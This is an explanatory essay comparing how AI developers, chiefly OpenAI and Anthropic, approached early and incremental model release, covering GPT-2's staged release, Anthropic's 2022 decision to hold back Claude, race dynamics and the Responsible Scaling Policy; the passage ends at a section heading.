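# How AI developers other than OpenAI adopted or rejected early, incremental release

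## What early and incremental release means, and OpenAI's version of it

After training an artificial intelligence model, a company has to decide who may use it and how soon. Some companies have kept models to themselves, some sell access through a website, and some put the entire model online for anyone to copy. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, calls its policy iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public early and in small steps, watching how people use them, and applying what it learns to the next one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the strategy was "quite controversial at the time" and had since "become the industry standard". Whether other developers did adopt it depends partly on what exactly the strategy includes.

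### Models, weights and the range of release options

A language model is a program that continues text. GPT-2, the model with which OpenAI's release policy begins, learned to do this by repeatedly predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. What it learned is stored in 1.5 billion numbers, called parameters or weights, which were adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, train it further on new material (fine-tuning), and weaken the safety behaviour the developer built in. The developer cannot take the copy back. Publishing the weights for download is called an open-weight release.

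Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. The developer can then monitor how people use the model, limit how much they use it, change it, and cut off anyone who abuses it.

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts the ways of releasing an AI system into six levels, from total secrecy to total openness, and places example systems by how their developers first released them.

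| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The model in steps, over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app in which to type requests | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
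| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Levels lower in the table let outside researchers examine a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over misuse. The staged level fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a schedule, while the other five describe a kind of access. A developer can stage a download, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or stage a hosted service by admitting more users each month.

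Any kind of access short of full openness can be gated, so that the developer chooses who gets it. Gating works tolerably for hosted systems but badly for downloads, because people share files. Solaiman cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, released a hosted version. A release may also include documents, such as safety test results, which developers usually collect in a model card or system card. Solaiman found a trend toward more closed releases among systems announced between 2018 and 2022, strongest among large companies with powerful models.

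*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible. It divides access into resourcing (who can afford to run the model), technical usability (who has the skill and the interface) and utility (whether it does what people need, in their language, for instance). The paper compares four leading models. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it required at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in all, not counting servers. Anthropic kept the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet secret, but a person with a laptop could use it for $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. The closed model was therefore more accessible to most people, including those with bad intentions and little technical skill.

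### Early, incremental, public

Under iterative deployment, a developer commits to releasing each model soon after building it, keeping the increase in capability between releases small, and giving anyone access.

It is hard to measure how early a release is. One could count the days from the end of training to the first outside use, but developers often don't disclose when training ended, and it has no clean end because they go on fine-tuning. OpenAI (2022) disclosed that the model underneath ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, and the chatbot appeared on 30 November. That is a wait of most of a year, but the wait from the last round of fine-tuning was shorter, by an amount OpenAI did not state. The count also doesn't show how the developer used the time, such as for safety testing or product work.

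Whether releases are *incremental* is harder to measure. The frequency of releases is easy to count but is a poor measure of how large each step is. OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026, a week after GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. But the company described GPT-6.1 Sol as offering nearly the intelligence of its Astra model at a fifth of the price, so the frequent releases partly reflect price cuts. A better measure compares what successive models can do. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the largest version of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model. OpenAI reported scores out of ten of 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for the full 1.5 billion. The final step roughly doubled the size of the model but added only 0.19 points,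 and OpenAI gave that small gain as a reason to go ahead.

The answer also depends on which earlier models the release is compared with. By November 2019 other organisations had already published language models larger than GPT-2, so the step was even smaller when measured against the best model anyone had released. A company that trails its rivals can therefore make a large jump from its own previous model without exposing the public to anything new.

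Solaiman's gradient shows how public a release is, after adjusting for price, hardware, waiting lists, and limits by country or age. A free chatbot that anyone can open is more public than an interface for approved businesses. An open-weight model is public in another sense too, because nobody can withdraw it later.

A developer can accept one of these commitments and reject another. If it gives a new model to a few chosen firms the week it is ready, the release is early but not public. A developer that publishes its weights every two years releases publicly, but the steps between its models may be very large. A developer might also move in small steps but hold each model back for months of testing, so that its releases are incremental but slow.

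### GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI's own releases do not consistently match the three parts either. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, releasing only a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce the result, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for a discussion about publication.

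In May OpenAI named the method "staged release", released the next size up, and gave selected partners the two largest versions. It released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. Between stages, outside groups tested how the model could be misused. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

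OpenAI released the full model anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), defended the nine-month delay as leaving time to study risks as the models grew and giving the public time to get used to trusting text a little less. It conceded that secrecy had limits, because motivated people could replicate the work from what OpenAI had already described. Some researchers thought the caution sensible and others thought it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

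For GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights private and offered the model through an API, starting in June 2020 with a private beta for approved customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too big and costly for most organisations to run themselves, and an API let the company respond to misuse by adjusting access, which is impossible once a model is open. Staff reviewed each proposed application before it went live.

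The best evidence OpenAI has offered for learning by release came from two years of this approach. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways its researchers had not foreseen or had thought would be rare. They had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but they also met spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies. A cap on the length of outputs turned out to have little effect on violations. By then OpenAI had ended the waiting list. In a footnote, the company added that it did not mean all developers should take the same approach, and that there could be value in different developers pursuing different paths.

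OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and the launch post has a section headed "Iterative deployment". The company asked users to flag bad answers and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. In a press account that Willison (2023) excerpted, the highest guess in an employees' betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, but the service reached a million within five days.

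OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly and in stages, eventually making it fully public. GPT-3 was a big step, which OpenAI later called much more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark, and it went first to a selected few. ChatGPT was public from its first day, but technically it was a modest advance on models that OpenAI's paying customers already had. It was new in being free and easy to use. If one of these releases is taken as the model for iterative deployment, the meaning of the term depends heavily on which one.

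### The doctrine in OpenAI's own texts

OpenAI gave its fullest early statement of this approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. It added that planning in a vacuum is very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and that deploying weaker systems first reduces the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI also wanted wide use because it believed broad access spreads benefits and decentralises power.

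In the same text, OpenAI wrote that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. It named three dangers that might shift it: empowering malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race". It gave no threshold and did not say who would decide. OpenAI later supplied thresholds for some of this in its Preparedness Framework, a written policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. As OpenAI (2024) described the framework to a US government agency, it graded models from Low to Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and barred the release of any model rated High or Critical until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. The listed areas did not include a race between developers, so that part of the 2023 condition remained a matter of judgement.

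OpenAI explained the reasoning behind this practice in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment, and now saw it as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is discontinuous, it argued, today's systems are only practice for that moment, and it makes sense to treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The central premise of OpenAI's current doctrine is that progress is continuous, and someone who expects a jump in abilities at some stage has much less reason to accept the doctrine.

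The 2025 text also says that when a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI might test it in secure settings, release it into constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or publish tools the AI developed without releasing the AI itself. All of these give up public release but keep some of the learning. Restricting a release became a practical question in June 2026, when the US government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level required the company to add stronger safeguards.

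### Brundage's objection

OpenAI used GPT-2 to illustrate the older, discontinuous way of thinking. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had worked on that release, publicly objected within days. Nolan (2025) collected his remarks in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The GPT-2 release, Brundage wrote, "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked the company for its care. By his account, none of this rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. His larger worry was that if GPT-2 becomes the standard example of needless alarm, the burden of proof will fall on anyone who wants to delay a model, and companies will "just keep shipping" unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

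The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage on the history. The reasons they give for caution are fake news, spam, impersonation and time for discussion, and the announcement does not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. Brundage co-authored those documents and so has a stake in how people remember them, but anyone can check the wording. OpenAI's 2024 comment to the government also began its account of release policy with GPT-2. The company still disagrees with Brundage about whether the caution was out of proportion. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern over GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but he accepted the continuity Brundage insisted on by crediting that concern with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

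The definition of iterative deployment depends partly on whether GPT-2's release counts as an example of it. If it does, the policy allows a developer to withhold a model for nine months while outsiders study it, and "early" is the weakest of the policy's three parts. If GPT-2's release was instead the mistake that the policy corrected, long delays need special justification.

### The case for the doctrine and the case against it

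Supporters make three arguments for early, incremental release. First, developers learn from real users, who do things that a laboratory does not think of, as the GPT-3 record shows. Second, schools, employers and legislators need time to adapt, and they respond to systems they can try for themselves. Third, if developers hold models back while capability keeps growing, the eventual release brings everyone several years of change at once, including any failures that nobody had the chance to find in weaker versions. These arguments do not all support the same part of the doctrine. OpenAI learned much of what it did from GPT-3 while access was still gated, so learning from use requires many and varied users, but perhaps not public release. Adaptation does require public release, and it also requires small steps.

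Critics answer that each release also affects competitors. It shows them what is possible and what customers will pay for, and gives them a reason to cut short their own testing, which is the unsafe race that OpenAI listed among its conditions for stopping. Critics also object that the method finds harms by letting them happen. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to dangerous behaviour before anyone has fully mitigated it, and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". In the same article, Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the one before, and doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. If they differ more,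 lessons from one model may not carry over to the next, and OpenAI itself acknowledged in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The objection about harm is strongest for open-weight releases, because a developer that discovers a problem in use can warn people and fix the next version but cannot repair the copies already on other people's machines.

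## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had a working chatbot, the first version of Claude, but chose not to release it. Iterative deployment would have called for an early public release. Anthropic was then a San Francisco company about a year old, with roughly 50 staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left in late 2020 with six senior colleagues because, by his account, he did not think OpenAI's leaders were serious about building the technology in the right way.

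### The reasons Anthropic has given

Anthropic gave its account of the decision in *Core views on AI safety*, an essay posted on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it mainly for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available model had narrowed.

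Those sentences come from a passage on why Anthropic mostly does not publish research that makes AI systems more capable, which is that it does not want to speed up progress. Demonstrating a strong model could also speed up progress. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic wrote that safety researchers need large models because some safety methods only work on them and some dangers may only appear in them, but that a company that builds them may hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. Keeping Claude unreleased let Anthropic do safety research on it without publicly demonstrating its capabilities.

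In a February 2026 podcast interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath (The Singju Post, *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei*, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He described "a one-time overhang" in which a few companies could see how powerful the models had become but the public had not yet found out. Anthropic waited until someone else released a chatbot, then concluded that the race had begun and felt free to release its own. He thought the world had "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

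The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different rules. Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic releases a model once the difference between it and the best publicly available model is small enough, a test it could apply to every later model. The 2026 rule depends on a single event, the first release of a powerful chatbot by anyone, and gives no reason to hold back any model after that. ChatGPT's launch satisfied both rules, so Anthropic's conduct in 2022 doesn't show which one it was following. The difference became important later, when people argued over whether Anthropic had promised not to lead the field.

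A reader in an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* also pointed out an odd implication of the 2023 wording. If the gap had become "smaller" but had not closed, Anthropic released Claude while it was still better than anything the public could use. The reader guessed that Claude was ahead of public models but not of other laboratories' private ones.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei also said that the company delayed Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it was unsure it wanted to start a race. But if safety was the obstacle, safety test results should have determined the release date, and ChatGPT's release was not evidence of whether Claude was safe. Neither Amodei nor the company names, in any of these accounts, a test that Claude had to pass.

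At the same event, Amodei made a good case for OpenAI's approach. He said that developers can test a model before release and let government institutes test it too, but they don't truly know what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". He hoped that monitoring one model in use would reveal early signs of how people might misuse the next. Although Anthropic rejected early release in 2022, its chief executive accepted OpenAI's main argument for it by 2025 at the latest.

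### How long the hold-back lasted

Accounts differ on when Claude was ready. Anthropic dates the training of the first version to spring 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, reports that the company finished a new chatbot that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Both can be right if Anthropic kept refining the model after its first training run, as OpenAI did with the model behind ChatGPT.

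OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude to the public 104 days later, on 14 March 2023. Counting from spring 2022, Anthropic waited between nine and twelve months to launch Claude, including six to nine months before ChatGPT's launch. Amodei's figure of "roughly six months" is close to the time between the end of spring and ChatGPT's launch, or between the end of summer and Claude's.

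Fear of starting a race can't explain the last 104 days before Claude's public launch, because by then the race had started. Anthropic may have needed the time to test the model or to build a product around it. Money may also have influenced the timing. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in Anthropic, went bankrupt in November 2022. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that Anthropic began a limited deployment about two months after the bankruptcy and about a month before Google invested. This is one person's memory, and it doesn't show why Anthropic chose that time. It is consistent with Anthropic's statement on 8 March, six days before the public launch, that it had already begun to deploy Claude.

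Anthropic could choose when to release Claude, but any other capable developer could give the public its first powerful chatbot sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies could each release such a product and that each has a 5% chance of doing so in any month. The probability that all five are still waiting after six months is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If one company commits to waiting, the exponent falls to 24 and the probability rises to about 29%. One company's restraint makes an early release a little less likely, and the effect shrinks as the number of rivals grows.

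Amodei said that in 2022 a couple of other companies could see how strong the models were, and Google had a chatbot that it had not released. Meta had released one called BlenderBot, which flopped. A release could therefore start a race only if the product was good enough for large numbers of people to want it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. In this game theory example, two prisoners can each betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. For two AI developers, betraying means releasing a model and staying silent means holding it back. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Anthropic's rank first and OpenAI's second. Perrigo gives no numbers, and these show only the order of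 preference.

| | OpenAI holds back | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anthropic releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If OpenAI waits, Anthropic gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If OpenAI releases, Anthropic gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to OpenAI. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited.

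A company with these preferences, however, would not have held Claude back. Anthropic's behaviour makes more sense if it ranked joint restraint above being the only one to release, which means swapping its 3 and its 4 in the table. Its best move is then to wait while OpenAI waits and release once OpenAI releases, which is what it did. If OpenAI had shared those preferences, both could have kept waiting for as long as each trusted the other, a situation game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt. If OpenAI had the preferences in the table, it would release and Anthropic would follow.

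Restraint can only win cooperation from other developers if they know about it. Anthropic did not publish its account of holding back Claude until 98 days after ChatGPT came out. In November 2022, OpenAI reportedly heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which sounds more like preparation for a launch than like restraint.

The table assumes that both companies preferred joint waiting to joint release, but OpenAI may not have. OpenAI regarded release as the way to make models safer, so it had no reason to see release as a betrayal. It did later list an unsafe race among the dangers that might change its plans, so both companies worried about a race, but they disagreed about whether a long wait was the remedy.

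Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry "so there is no prisoner's dilemma". He tried to do this through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, in which the company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels without strong enough safeguards. Unlike the 2022 decision, the pledge was public and rivals could copy it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Anthropic later weakened the policy, and in February 2026 Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explaining that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

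### The delay as a costly signal

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can credibly show what they intend to do with AI. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy and a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote it.

The paper is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will cause the sender political, reputational or monetary harm if it backs down. Promises are easy to make, so an observer learns more from conduct that would be hard to fake. The paper distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A sender can tie its hands by committing itself before an audience. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities. Installment costs are paid over time, for example through continued verification of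 a system. Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be recovered later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

Toner and her co-authors classified the delay of Claude as an installment cost. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes them as writing that Anthropic, by waiting for another company to release a similarly capable product, had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT "appeared to spur".

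The cost was large. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within about two months, and Perrigo estimated that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But the delay fits CSET's definition only loosely, because the definition involves a penalty for backing down from a commitment, and in March 2023 Anthropic was still only planning to make commitments that outsiders could check. If it had released Claude in September 2022, hardly anyone would have known that it had changed its mind.

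Perrigo reported that many people concerned with AI safety regarded the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and fame. When Kamath suggested that people distrust companies that claim to do good, Amodei gave the delay as his first example of the actions by which to judge Anthropic. Futurism called his account "mythologizing". Anthropic lost customers by holding Claude back in 2022, but the decision has since become useful to its reputation, so Amodei's recent accounts are weaker evidence of his motives than Anthropic's essay of March 2023. That essay warned of competitive races in general but did not give them as the reason for holding Claude back.

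Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in *The New York Times* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper. He thought it was dangerous to the company at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. According to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a *New York Times* story reprinted by the Star-Advertiser, she also offered to write an apology to the board, and Altman accepted.

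People with knowledge of the calls told the newspaper that Altman then phoned other directors and said that one of them, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson said that her version differed significantly from Altman's recollection. The Decoder, drawing on a *New Yorker* article, reported that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that during talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

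The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. The paper was one of several causes of the dismissal. The directors had also argued for months over vacant seats, and some thought Altman was not candid with them about other matters. Altman saw praise for Anthropic's delay as a threat to OpenAI, which suggests the delay still had some effect as a signal a year later.

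### Why ChatGPT came out when it did

The strongest evidence that holding Claude back did not work comes from reports that Anthropic's unreleased chatbot prompted the launch of ChatGPT, which Anthropic had been trying to avoid. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that rumours of the chatbot led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT out. Reuters published a detailed version in June 2026, which Inside Retail carried. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with its next large model, GPT-4. They said that in mid-November 2022 Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to build one as fast as they could. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one of the four recalled.

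An earlier *New York Times* story, published in February 2023 and reprinted by Khaleej Times, supports much of this. According to the story, an executive told OpenAI's staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later. Some of OpenAI's leaders worried that rivals might upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. They also reasoned that quickly releasing a chatbot built on an older model would bring in feedback to improve the new one. The story does not name the rivals.

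The two reports agree on the date, the deadline and the fear of being overtaken. They differ on whether the fear was of Anthropic in particular, and on whether the wish for feedback, the rationale for iterative deployment, mattered at all. Both rely on anonymous sources. The 2023 report's sources spoke within about three months of the events. The 2026 report's sources spoke while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, when they may have been more tempted to tell a story of long rivalry.

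Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI bears on the haste of ChatGPT's launch, but not on its cause. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner told the court the board learned of the launch from social media. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it. Neither witness is neutral. Toner lost her board seat in the fight with Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

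### The effect on the race

Whether holding Claude back slowed the race depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had released Claude at the end of summer 2022, the public would have had a capable chatbot about three months earlier. Amodei's "few months" seems about right in that case if Claude would have caught on, which is far from certain. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, which had about 375 employees. The service suffered frequent outages and probably cost millions of dollars a week to run. Anthropic, with 50 people, might have struggled to serve that demand, or might have attracted little of it, as Meta had with BlenderBot.

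If Reuters's sources are right, OpenAI might have kept to its plan to launch its assistant with GPT-4 had it heard nothing about Claude. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, the same day as Claude, so the rumour may have brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months, roughly as much time as holding Claude back saved. Both estimates are loose, since GPT-4's date might have changed and another company might have launched first. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for not releasing Claude once it existed, but it is much less clear that building Claude and letting word of it get out left the race any slower than if Anthropic had not built it.

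A later launch would also have had drawbacks. The public got two moderate steps, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Under the plan OpenAI reportedly dropped, people would have met a free chatbot and a much stronger model at the same time, which is the kind of jump iterative deployment aims to avoid. ChatGPT's release did provoke a scramble, with Google declaring a "code red" and hurrying its own AI products. But as Perrigo notes, the release also alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years, and by July 2023 he was testifying about them to the US Senate. Legislators had little reason to act during any months Anthropic gained for safety research. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo about the decision. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

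## Anthropic's releases after ChatGPT and the dispute over leading the race

Anthropic released new models regularly after ChatGPT came out, but for the first year they trailed GPT-4, the best publicly available model. Claude 2, released in July 2023, could take in longer documents than its rivals but was still clearly weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family and said that Opus, the strongest version, outperformed its peers on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The company said it planned frequent updates over the following months.

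Opus was not far ahead. Sceptics noted that, apart from a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, it scored little better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and worse than an updated GPT-4 from November 2023. Claude 3 was a small step beyond what the public already had, of the kind iterative deployment recommends. But Anthropic was now presenting itself as the leader, and its later models made that easier to believe. At the end of 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, covered the newest leading models in *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, and they came from Google and Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The nonprofit's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described the model as significantly more capable than Anthropic's earlier releases.

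The Claude 3 announcement surprised many people who work on AI safety. They believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, meaning not to release anything much more capable than the best models already available.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Anthropic never published such a promise. Its March 2023 essay contains only the wish not to speed up progress and the remark about the narrowing gap. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Amodei said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than those of other organisations, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT and had afterwards done a lot "to stay on the frontier". A company could hold to all these attitudes and still release the best model in the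 world one day. In a more aggressive leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The evidence for a firmer promise comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for another company to move before catching up. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, had the same impression.

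Anthropic and some of its employees deny that there was a commitment. Someone who asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art reported that it said no, and that it thought Claude 3 was noticeably ahead when it came out. One employee recalled that, before joining, they had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release, with no rule against leading. When a critic raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees at a social event, some replied that the company had generally been trying to stay behind a couple of years earlier but had never explicitly committed to it.

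If the employees were right, Anthropic did intend to stay behind and later dropped that intention. Moskovitz and Gwern were recalling conversations, and listeners worried about a race may have mistaken a plan Amodei described for a promise. Yet their accounts agree, and Gwern's is specific. Claude 1 and Claude 2 don't settle the matter, because Anthropic may have been choosing to release second-best models or may have been a small company that could not yet match OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude 3 believing it was noticeably ahead of the public state of the art.

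Gwern saw no contradiction with the investor pitch, since a company can keep a stronger model in reserve and still be impossible to catch. Others doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had pledged to sell inferior products. Ivan Vendrov, a junior employee at the time, recalled in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that there were commercial plans from the start. He wrote that by November 2022 the company had mostly settled on uses such as automating customer support, to earn revenue, raise more money and train bigger models. He was writing from memory four years later, and warned that he had seen only a small part of the company.

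The critics' best complaint is that if Anthropic stopped intending to stay behind in the race, it never announced when or why. Safety-minded engineers and investors may have joined or backed the company because they thought it would stay behind.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy changed the question

Anthropic's defenders answered that the company had set out its strategy in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, six months before Claude 3. The policy pledged to tie release to safeguards through a four-step process.

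Anthropic defines capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous, and staff test new models for them. One such ability is significantly helping people with an undergraduate-level technical background make chemical or biological weapons. Staff originally relied on tests fixed in advance, but from October 2024 they had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They repeated the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements.

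The third step is to match the model with safeguards, which Anthropic groups into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The weapons ability above requires ASL-3 safeguards. These include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for vetted users, testers and bug bounties to find ways around the screening, and tighter security for the weights. The last step is deciding whether to release the model, which Anthropic could do only with the safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

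Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic also measured a model's risk against a baseline that left out other companies' language models, reasoning that a rival's dangerous release did not justify one of its own. The policy therefore leads to different decisions from the March 2023 rule about the gap between Anthropic's models and public ones.

| Model | Rule in the March 2023 essay | Policy, 2023 to 2025 |
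|---|---|---|
| Well ahead of all public models, below the danger thresholds | Hold back | Release |
| Level with a rival's public model, dangerous without safeguards | Release | Hold back until safeguards are ready |

Anthropic said Claude 3 was ahead of public models. The model was also below the thresholds, since the company wrote in October 2024 that models under its ASL-2 safeguards had not yet reached potentially harmful ones, so the policy allowed its release. A harmless model can still speed up a race by showing rivals what is possible, but the four steps do not cover this effect. One critic said the 2023 wording was equally consistent with staying at or behind the frontier, so readers could not tell that Anthropic's position had changed. In practice, the policy brought Anthropic's approach close to that of OpenAI, which also releases models as they become ready, subject to a written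 check for certain dangers.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

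### The end of the promise to pause alone

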